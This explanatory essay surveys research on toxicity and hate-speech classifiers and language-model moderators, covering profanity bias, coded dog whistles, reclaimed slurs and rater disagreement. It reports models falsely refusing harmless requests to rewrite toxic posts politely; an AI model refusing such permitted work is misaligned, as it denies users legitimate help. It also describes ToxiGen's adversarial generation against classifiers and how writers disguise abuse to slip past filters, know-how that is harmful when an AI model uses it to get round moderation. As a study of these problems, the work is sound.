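Of the 690 flags, 234 are correct, so precision is 34%. Recall is 234 out of 400, or 58.5% overall, but the classifier catches 87% of one kind of abuse and 30% of the other.

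Overall recall also depends on how many of the toxic comments contain profanity. If 350 of the 400 did, the same classifier would have a recall of 80%. If only 50 did, its recall would be 37%. A company that tested its classifier mostly on profane abuse could therefore report a good result that wouldn't hold on a site where less of the abuse is profane.

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the clean abuse but also wrongly flag more harmless comments. Suppose the four rates in the table rose to 95%, 60%, 80% and 6%. Recall would rise to 77.5%, but precision would drop to 23%, and the site would have 1,330 flags to deal with. It would catch 76 more toxic comments and wrongly flag 564 more harmless ones. Most of the extra errors come from the 9,000 ordinary comments, where each additional percentage point adds 90 wrongful flags, while an additional point on the clean abuse catches two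 more comments.

### Test sentences for different kinds of hate

Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck, their collection of 3,728 test sentences, to expose gaps that an overall score doesn't show. They listed 59 things that a hate speech classifier should handle, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organizations that mostly monitor online hate. They then wrote tests for 29 of them, 18 covering ways of expressing hate and 11 covering harmless sentences that resemble it. Five people checked each sentence, and the researchers kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label.

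The table shows the share of hateful sentences that three classifiers caught. The Perspective figures are based on its identity attack score in December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Kind of hateful sentence | Perspective | BERT trained on Davidson's tweets | BERT trained on Founta's tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| With profanity | 100% | 83% | 73% |
| Direct threat | 100% | 87% | 76% |
| Dehumanizing ("[group] are scum") | 99% | 91% | 81% |
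| Implicit ("[group] belong in a zoo") | 85% | 71% | 61% |
| With a slur | 66% | 60% | 41% |
| With altered spelling (five tests) | 68–89% | 44–70% | 38–59% |

All three classifiers caught threats, which contained no profanity, at least as often as they caught hate with profanity, so clean language alone wasn't enough to evade them. They did worse on sentences that only implied contempt.

Even the 85% for implicit hate may overstate how well Perspective detects it. These sentences name the group they attack, and the same score wrongly flagged 46% of sentences like "I love [group]", so the group's name may have caused many of the correct flags.

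The low figures for slurs seem to contradict the evidence that classifiers react strongly to them. A fourth classifier, the commercial service SiftNinja, fits that evidence better. It caught half of the sentences with slurs but only 1.4% of those with profanity and none of the implicit ones. How strongly Perspective reacts seems to depend on the slur.

Mendelsohn and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, filled 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck with slurs, ordinary group names or coded terms, making 7,665 sentences. On average, Perspective scored sentences with slurs lower than those with ordinary group names, and the gap was widest for antisemitic slurs. The n-word was an exception, almost always scoring above "Black" in the same sentence. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not have recognized some slurs as words for a group. The word-count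 explanation predicts this for slurs that rarely appear in training comments.

### Coded terms

That study was mainly about dog whistles, which have an innocent meaning for most people and a second, often hateful meaning for a few. "Cosmopolitan", for example, usually means "worldly", but some antisemites use it to mean "Jewish". Perspective gave the hateful templates lower scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack when they contained a dog whistle than when they contained a slur or a group's ordinary name. This was true of racist, antisemitic and transphobic dog whistles.

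Perspective estimates how readers will react, and most readers of a sentence attacking "cosmopolitans" would see a strange complaint about well-travelled people. These low scores therefore aren't necessarily errors by its own standard, but they are a serious failure for Jewish readers who know what the writer means.

Giving coded terms such as dog whistles a larger weight would create new false positives. Mendelsohn and colleagues collected 340 dog whistles, including references to bankers and the Federal Reserve, and warn that many may be used more often in their innocent sense than in their coded one. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) therefore treats the problem as telling the two senses apart. It presents a large set of coded examples for training models, including uses of "soy" to call somebody liberal and therefore weak.

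### Hate without slurs or swear words

ToxiGen, a dataset by Hartvigsen and colleagues, contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic. The researchers gave the language model GPT-3 examples of hateful or harmless sentences about a group, and it wrote all the statements in the same style.

For 14,174 of the statements, they also made GPT-3 work against a toxicity classifier. As it chose each word, it favoured words with a high value of

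0.5 × log(probability of the word) + 0.5 × log(probability of the desired verdict)

The first term keeps the sentence natural. The program searched for hateful sentences that the classifier would label harmless when the examples were hateful, and for harmless sentences that it would flag when the examples were harmless.

The researchers found no profanity or slurs in 98.2% of the statements. This figure covers both the toxic half and the harmless half. Among the toxic statements, the share ranges from 93.9% for those about Asian people to 99.8% for those about people with mental disabilities. The researchers set out to produce such sentences, so the 98.2% doesn't measure how much real hate speech avoids profanity and slurs.

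The count does show how different ToxiGen is from older training data. The same count gives 26% for Founta's collection and 30% for Davidson's. The 26% presumably covers only harmful tweets, because Yin and Zubiaga found a slur or swear word in just 8% of Founta's harmless tweets.

Further training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers by 7% to 19% on three collections of implicit hate that people had written or helped to write. So classifiers miss implicit hate partly because they lack suitable training data.

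### Commercial services in 2024

Results from 2020 or 2023 may not describe later versions of Perspective. In their survey of research on the service, Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a newer version moved about 10,000 texts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 90 words, and that this limit was undocumented. Abuse after that point therefore had no effect on the score.

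For *Lost in Moderation*, a more recent audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024, using texts from four collections. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, while ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of social media posts, contain more implicit hate and stereotypes. The table shows the share of hateful texts that each service missed.

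| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | Social Bias Inference Corpus | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Google | 2% | 4% | 22% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 10% | 42% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 9% | 53% | 54% (see below) |
| Perspective | 21% | 21% | 55% | 75% |

The audit reports that OpenAI missed 33% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, but this doesn't match its other figures. OpenAI's overall error rate was 29.7%, and it flagged 5.6% of harmless statements. The sample had equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements, so the overall error rate is the average of the error rates for the two groups. OpenAI must therefore have missed about 54% of the hateful statements.

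With either figure, every service missed more hate in the two implicit collections than in the two explicit ones. Google missed the least, but only by flagging 39% to 77% of harmless texts, depending on the collection.

The collections differ in other ways that could widen the gap. Civil Comments has longer texts, and the researchers used only comments on which all raters agreed, which are probably easier to classify. Jigsaw also published Civil Comments, so it may have trained Perspective on some of those comments.

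Two of the researchers read a sample of the misses and noted the apparent causes. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28%, depending on the service. In another 15% to 22%, the service seems to have classified a hateful claim as a neutral description. New or indirect names for a group accounted for 8% to 15%, and altered spellings for at most 3%. The researchers thought that 7% to 12% of the sample wasn't hateful.

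Pleasant words can also cause classifiers to miss hateful statements. In missed statements from ToxiGen, Shapley values showed that words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" were among those that lowered the scores most. Perspective missed a statement that disabled people should earn less because they are less "competent".

### Uneven protection for different groups

Perspective's accuracy on HateCheck was nearly the same for all seven target groups, between 79.6% and 80.8%, counting hateful and harmless sentences together. The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets got only 35% right for women and about 70% for every other group. The labels may explain this, since Davidson's raters tended to treat sexist words as offensive rather than hateful. The model trained on Founta's tweets was least accurate for disabled people, at 37%.

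HateCheck puts every group into the same sentences, so it can't test stereotypes that apply to only one group. Hartmann and colleagues instead used texts about each group. They measured a version of the AUC in which half of the test set is texts about the group and the other half is a random sample of the whole collection.

| Group | Perspective, Civil Comments | Perspective, ToxiGen | OpenAI, Civil Comments | OpenAI, ToxiGen |
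|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Black people | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Disabled people | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Jewish people | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Latino people | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Muslims | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Women | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The groups do not rank in a consistent order. Perspective does best on texts about Latino people in Civil Comments and worst on them in ToxiGen, though only 130 of the Civil Comments texts were about them. Perspective does worse on ToxiGen than on Civil Comments for every group, whereas OpenAI's service does better on ToxiGen for every group except Latino people. Perspective's most consistent weakness in these results is on texts about LGBTQ people, which rank last or second to last in both collections.

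A low AUC can come from hateful texts that score too low or harmless ones that score too high. The audit's other results suggest that the services miss hate towards disabled, Asian and Latino people. The researchers suspect that training data contains too few examples of it, which would also explain why the services often gave Latino identity terms lower scores than "white".

### One day on Twitter

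All of these collections contain far more hate than a real website does. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this by drawing 240,000 tweets at random from one day, 21 September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English dominates Twitter. Three raters labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones.

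The researchers tested Perspective's identity attack score and other publicly available models. Their average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, had a mean of 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Much of that drop would happen even if a classifier were equally good everywhere. Suppose it catches half of all hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of other tweets. Its precision is 98% when half of the tweets are hateful, but 26% when 0.7% are. Random scoring would achieve an average precision of about 69% on the English version of HateCheck and 0.7% on a typical day of tweets, so 9.4% is far better than chance, though still poor for anyone who has to act on the flags.

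Offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, and in the English and American samples they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top. Swearing and insults that didn't target anyone's identity were therefore taking places in the moderators' queue that should have gone to hateful tweets.

This result is compatible with HateCheck, although Perspective's identity attack score flagged only 2% of the harmless sentences with profanity there. "Offensive" also covers insults and threats, and the same score flagged 15% of HateCheck's abuse against individuals and 37% of its abuse against groups such as artists or capitalists. When such abuse is much more common than hate, even a modest error rate fills the top of the list with it.

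Tonneau and colleagues also looked at hateful tweets that didn't reach the top 1% of scores. Political hate was over-represented among these tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, and gender-based hate in 7. Religious and racial hate were under-represented in most samples.

The result for politics depends on the definition of hate speech. The researchers count "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but Röttger and colleagues would not, because political parties aren't on their list of protected groups. This matters because political hate made up to 66% of all hate in the German sample. The result for gender is harder to dismiss, since every common definition of hate speech includes hatred of women.

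The targets that training data covers seem to matter more than the amount of data. Across the 12 samples, models did better where academic datasets covered the same targets as the real hate (a correlation of 0.76), but their performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. Perspective's average precision was 43% for India, where 41% of the hate was religious, and 12% for the United States. These comparisons are rough because there were only 12 samples, one of which contained just 31 hateful tweets.

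The study also estimated how much hate moderators would find by reviewing only the highest-scoring tweets. Reviewing the top 1% would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. Reviewing the top 10% would usually find 70% to 90%, though only 40% in Turkish.

In a sample of 20,000 tweets with 140 hateful ones, reviewers would find about 42 hateful tweets in the first 200 they read. They would find about 70 more in the next 1,800, or one in every 26. Reviewing 10% of all English tweets would mean reading 5.1 million a day. Platforms may do better with private models and user information, which the researchers couldn't test.

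### Whether writers change their wording

A classifier that penalizes profanity gives hostile writers a reason to stop swearing. Someone whose comment is removed can say much the same thing without profanity, and others can copy the wording that stays up.

In the example with 10,000 comments, suppose half of the people writing profane abuse did this. The classifier would catch 177 toxic comments instead of 234, and recall would fall from 58.5% to 44%. If the site measured abuse by the number of comments caught, it would see a 24% drop, although people were writing as much abuse as before.

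Some writers change their words to get past filters. News commenters disguise the spelling of insults, and Mendelsohn and colleagues cite research on white supremacists on the forum 4chan who invented innocent-looking substitutes for slurs. These examples don't show how common the practice is.

In speeches to the US Congress from 1920 to 2020, racial dog whistles became more frequent after the Supreme Court ordered schools to desegregate in 1954, and their use kept rising until the 1990s. Historians likewise say that politicians turned to coded appeals as open racism became unacceptable. However, the counts include literal uses of phrases such as "property rights", and the politicians were responding to public opinion rather than software.

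The Nextdoor trial with Perspective found no drop in the number of high-scoring posts that people wrote, and so no sign that they had changed their wording to avoid high scores. But they had little reason to change it, because Nextdoor hid their posts without telling them.

Penalties can also move abuse elsewhere without changing its wording. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied Voat, a site with little moderation, after Reddit banned several large communities between 2015 and 2020. Using a classifier trained on ToxiGen to detect implicit hate, they found that toxicity doubled over the period in six Voat communities on ordinary subjects such as gaming and funny pictures. They couldn't identify which newcomers came from Reddit, so they counted everyone who arrived after a ban, including people who would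 have joined anyway.

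## Whether language-model moderators have the same bias

As Perspective closes, platforms are turning to large language models, which let them write their own moderation rules. A moderator puts the rules and a comment into a prompt and asks whether the comment breaks them. A site that finds Perspective too strict about swearing can raise its threshold or switch to another of Perspective's scores, but it can't change what the scores measure.

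In principle, giving a language model a written policy could remove the problem of word weights. The policy can allow swearing about a late train and forbid swearing at another user, and the site can change the rule by editing a sentence instead of relabelling thousands of comments. Language models are also trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so they should be able to recognise friendly swearing.

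The opposing argument is that a prompt doesn't erase what a model has already learned. A model that strongly associates a word with abuse may flag a comment containing it under almost any policy. As described earlier, GPT-4o flagged harmless news comments far more often when they contained an offensive word.

Some of the replacements don't take a site's policy as input. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories and that Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". For models that do take a policy, whoever writes the prompt defines abuse, and people keep no better records of changes to prompts than Jigsaw kept of changes to Perspective.

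### A rule about swearing on gaming forums

Some of the most hopeful results concern otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had two experienced players label 4,308 posts from Reddit and the Chinese social network Weibo. They used Perspective's definition of toxicity, but added a rule that a complaint about a game or its story wasn't toxic for profanity or strong dissatisfaction unless it also contained a direct insult, slur, threat or harassment.

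They then compared ready-made classifiers with language models that received a prompt containing five examples. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| A small DeepSeek model | 0.15 | 0.08 |

On Reddit, only a quarter of the posts that Perspective flagged were toxic, and it found 39% of the toxic ones. For GPT-4o mini, both figures were 78%. A badly chosen threshold can't explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues used the thresholds that maximized Perspective's F1 on these posts. They also used the prompt that gave the language models the highest F1.

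Not all the language models moderated well. GPT-4o found only 10% of the toxic Reddit posts, and the small DeepSeek model did worse than Perspective on both sites. The scores don't show how much of the improvement came from handling profanity better, because many toxic posts on Weibo used slang or disguised spellings that Perspective may not have recognized. Still, a community with its own rule about swearing got a much closer match from the best models it could instruct than from any fixed classifier.

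### Slurs and context under a written policy

Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, studied how models weigh posts against a policy, using artificial social media posts that independently varied the slur, the presence of a swear word, the topic, and the user's apparent race and sex. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 received X's rules on hateful conduct and had to choose which post in each of almost 30,000 pairs a human should review first. A group of 1,854 Americans judged the same pairs.

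All three models wrote longer reasoning about the pairs of posts that took people longer. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 4.5 seconds longer on average, and each model's reasoning was more than one standard deviation longer. Gemini typically reasoned that equally offensive posts both broke the policy, then considered details such as the topic or the user's identity.

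So the models can use context, but they seem to rely on it most when the offensive words don't settle the choice between two posts. This is a sensible shortcut if one post contains a racist slur and the other is harmless, but it would fail if the choice were between a friendly use of a slur and politely worded hatred. The experiment couldn't reveal that failure because the hostility in its posts came mainly from the slurs. Davidson also measured the models' effort, not how much each word changed their verdicts.

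### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether models can tell friendly uses of a slur from hostile ones. They used 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, a homophobic slur (the f-word) and a derogatory word for women (the b-word). They tested four general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four systems built for moderation: OpenAI's moderation model, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the research institute AllenAI. They used Perspective as a baseline.

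The posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a 2026 paper by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues. They recruited 21 raters from the communities that the slurs target, and at least five raters judged each post. Among other questions, the raters answered whether the slur was reclaimed, supposing that the post's author belonged to the targeted group. The majority answer was yes for about 59% of the posts.

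Chance and Chang measured agreement with these majority answers using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a system labels 50 of 100 posts as reclaimed, and the raters label 59 as reclaimed. They would agree on 0.50 × 0.59 + 0.50 × 0.41 = 50% of the posts by chance. If they actually agree on 65%, kappa is 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30. If they agree on 45%, kappa is −0.10.

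Those two values are the lowest and highest that Chance and Chang found across all three slurs. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. As a group, systems built for moderation did no better than general ones.

The models failed in different ways. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, but its developers designed it to catch harmful requests to chatbots, and these posts weren't requests. OpenAI's moderation model gave many reclaimed uses high scores for hate or harassment, while giving many derogatory uses of the b-word hate scores near zero and low harassment scores. A low hate score can be right if someone insults one woman without attacking women in general, but the harassment score should then have been high.

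LlamaGuard 3 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a written policy solves the problem. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of characteristics such as race, so friendly uses of a slur don't qualify. Yet LlamaGuard flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates and usually assigned them to the hate category, just as it did with derogatory uses.

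The researchers Fasching and Lelkes ran a related test, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation service from the French company Mistral treated slurs as harmful even in sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", while other systems gave more weight to the positive message. Many readers would also consider that sentence harmful, because a slur can insult people even when the sentence praises them. Flagging it is therefore a weaker reason to fault a model than flagging a greeting between friends.

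### What a policy note changed

ShieldGemma makes it easier to see what a policy can change, because it takes the policy in its prompt and returns a score. The score is the logistic function of how much more strongly the model favours "Yes, this breaks the policy" than "No".

Chance and Chang added a note to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. With the note, scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but Chance and Chang conclude that the note lowered scores generally and didn't help ShieldGemma distinguish reclaimed uses from derogatory ones.

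The note could have shifted every post equally even though the scores of reclaimed posts fell twice as far as those of derogatory posts. Subtracting 1 from the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No" lowers a score of 0.60 to 0.36, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.87, so derogatory posts would fall less if they started nearer to 1. A uniform shift leaves the order of the posts, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, and the site could have achieved the same result by raising its threshold.

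The F1 of 0.64 is also lower than a program would get by calling every post reclaimed. That program would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.74. It would label 59% of the posts correctly, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate, both with the longer prompt described next.

That prompt, which defined reclaimed and derogatory use, improved the labels of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat, another general model. It also made words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", common in the models' explanations. "Reclamatory" became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang argue that definitions affect a model's justification more than its decision.

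The longer prompt also told models to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the raters had done, but the short prompt didn't. A model given the short prompt could understand a post and still disagree with the raters because it treated the author as an outsider. Some of the improvement may come from this information about the author, which real platforms often don't have, rather than from the definitions.

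### How far the raters agreed

Disagreement among the raters also limits what these results can show. Chance and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Raters from the same community barely agreed, and interviews suggested that personal history was part of the reason.

A standard formula estimates how closely the average answers of two separate panels would match. With k raters in each panel, the correlation is

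kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

For panels of five, this gives 0.57 for the b-word, 0.47 for the f-word and 0.24 for the n-word. The alphas cover several questions, so the values for this one may differ. But if a second panel from the same community would match the first only loosely on the n-word, we can't expect a model to match the first panel closely either.

The systems did best on the word that raters agreed about most and worst on the one they agreed about least. Chance and Chang see the results for the n-word as an unequal burden on Black users. They may be right, but unreliable labels would produce the same ranking. With 100 posts per word, random variation alone could also move a kappa by as much as 0.2. LlamaGuard's high flag rates are better evidence of a burden, because a user loses a friendly post when it is removed, even if raters would have disagreed about it.

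Except on the b-word, Perspective matched the raters better when they assumed that the author was an outsider. One would expect this from a classifier that has no information about the author and has learned mainly from hostile uses.

### Adding and masking swear words

Reclaimed slurs are an unusually hard case, and ordinary swearing might be easier. Ye, Song and colleagues, in *Profanity as a cue*, a paper for a Japanese conference in March 2026, tested this on sentences from HateCheck. They asked open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whether each sentence was hateful. They also tested Llama Guard 3 and Perspective. Then they changed the sentences in three ways:

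| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Mask the swear word | "The [mask] train is late again." |
| Replace it with a label | "The [profanity] train is late again." |
| Add a swear word at the end | "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve. Fuck." |

Masking the swear word in harmless sentences raised accuracy sharply, often to nearly 100%. Adding a swear word to harmless sentences that had none lowered accuracy sharply. Both results suggest that the models treated swearing as a sign of hate, which is the bias that a language model was supposed to avoid. Llama Guard 3 performed best overall, so training a model for moderation may help with swearing even if it doesn't help with reclaimed slurs.

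The results for hateful sentences are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell when Ye and colleagues masked the offensive word, most of all for Perspective. But the hateful sentences with profanity seem to have included slurs, and masking a slur can remove both the insult and the name of the group. A model that then no longer classifies the sentence as hateful may be correct. When Ye and colleagues added a swear word to hateful sentences that had none, the language models' classifications hardly changed. The models could evidently recognize many of these sentences as hateful without profanity.

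An added swear word can also change a sentence's meaning. Many of HateCheck's harmless sentences name a group. "I live with two Muslims" is neutral, but "I live with two Muslims. Fuck." sounds like a complaint about them. Some of the "errors" on harmless sentences when a swear word is added may therefore be reasonable readings.

Asking the models to reason step by step tended to help the larger ones and hurt the smaller ones. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it included an instruction to check for profanity or offensive language before deciding whether the text was hateful. A model that follows that instruction starts with the profanity it should disregard. The prompts also contained no policy on swearing, so the study shows how these models behave by default but not whether a site could correct that behavior.

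### Refusals to rewrite abuse

Refusals to handle offensive text provide a different kind of evidence. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to make toxic posts polite while keeping their meaning. The request is harmless, but the models refused it about 3% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the collection of posts.

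Im and colleagues divided each target group's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts. A ratio above 1 means models refused posts about the group more often than average.

| Subject of the post | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

Swear words appeared in about 50% of the refused posts from Davidson and colleagues' collection, 60% of those from ParaDetox, and 20% of those from HateXplain. Im and colleagues conclude that swear words affect refusals less than a post's overall toxicity does. If so, these models react more to the subject than to the swearing, which is nearly the opposite of the profanity view.

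The percentages alone can't support that conclusion. If 20% of all the HateXplain posts contained swear words, and 20% of the refused ones did too, swearing would have had no effect. If only 10% of all the posts did, swearing would have a ratio of 2, higher than any target group's. The toxicity measure is also a problem because it came from one of Unitary's classifiers, which may itself give swear words a large weight. Comparing that measure with the presence of swear words therefore doesn't separate a post's meaning from its vocabulary.

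Im and colleagues also translated English posts into Chinese, had a model rewrite them, and translated the results back. Refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The posts meant roughly the same thing in both languages, so the refusals must have depended heavily on the form of the text or on how the model had learned to refuse in each language. But this was a rewriting task, and a model that refuses to rewrite a post might still judge it correctly.

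### How Perspective's errors could reach its replacements

Perspective may have partly shaped how language models judge toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues describe three ways this could happen: developers used its scores to label training examples, to remove toxic text before training, and to evaluate finished models. In their survey, 29 papers used Perspective to filter training text, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. They name Google and DeepMind among the companies that reported filtering with it.

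The three uses would have different effects. If Perspective performed as it did in Surge AI's test, then out of 200 posts with profanity, half of them toxic, it would flag 87 of the toxic posts and 61 of the harmless ones.

| Use of Perspective | Result for the 200 posts |
|---|---|
| Labelling | 148 posts, or 74%, get a toxic label |
| Filtering | 39 harmless and 13 toxic posts remain |
| Grading | A moderator that makes no mistakes agrees with Perspective on 126 posts, or 63% |

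A model trained on these labels would inherit their error and learn that 74% of posts with profanity are toxic, when the true figure is 50%.

After filtering, three-quarters of the remaining posts are harmless, so a model trained on them wouldn't learn that swearing is usually abuse. But the filter has also removed nearly three-quarters of all the posts, so the model has fewer chances to learn how people use these words, whether abusively or harmlessly. Hartmann and colleagues raise a similar concern. They argue that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, LGBTQ people's writing and reclaimed slurs, which leaves models worse at understanding the people who write that way.

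Grading moderators by their agreement with Perspective could then hide the bias. A copy of Perspective would agree with it on all 200 posts and get a perfect grade, while the faultless moderator would get 63%, so a developer who chose by grade would pick the copy. The grades also depend on the version of Perspective. When other researchers rescored a well-known benchmark with a later version, the ranking of 37 language models changed.

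Hartmann and colleagues argue this without measuring it, and they didn't estimate how much of any current model's behaviour comes from Perspective. A developer could measure part of this effect by training two copies of a small model, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and comparing how well they recognize friendly swearing.

Jigsaw's influence also extends to the tests, because researchers trying to replace Perspective still partly use related classifiers to choose what to examine. Chance and colleagues used Detoxify to choose posts with very high or very low scores for identity attack, so their collection probably underrepresents posts that Detoxify found ambiguous. Unitary made both Detoxify and the classifier that Im and colleagues used.

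### Newer models

The results for reclaimed slurs and masked swear words come from GPT-4o and Llama 3, which date from 2024. Today's best models are several generations newer, so a platform using one may get better results.

Some evidence suggests that language models are still sensitive to particular words. Earlier examples include Claude Haiku 5.5's reaction to the word "you" and the verdicts that current models reversed when Wang and Song changed only the name of the group.

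A model may change its verdict even when nothing relevant in the prompt has changed, so a count of reversals needs a baseline. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on safety, toxicity and other judgements. The researchers repeated the same question, added random characters to the prompt, or reversed the order of two arguments. On average, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The study used items on which models were likely to be uncertain, so ordinary comments should produce fewer changes.

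Given that instability, the 0.9% of verdicts that one model reversed in Wang and Song's test could be mostly noise, but another model's 10.5% is harder to explain that way. The instability also means that two people who post the same borderline joke could get different verdicts, even if the site hasn't changed its policy.

A better test of whether a current model follows a site's written policy would be to give it the same friendly comments with and without a swear word, first under a policy that allows friendly swearing and then under one that bans all profanity. A model that followed the policy would flag the added word only under the ban. If it flagged the word under both, the written rules would have less effect on its decisions than the site's moderators thought.
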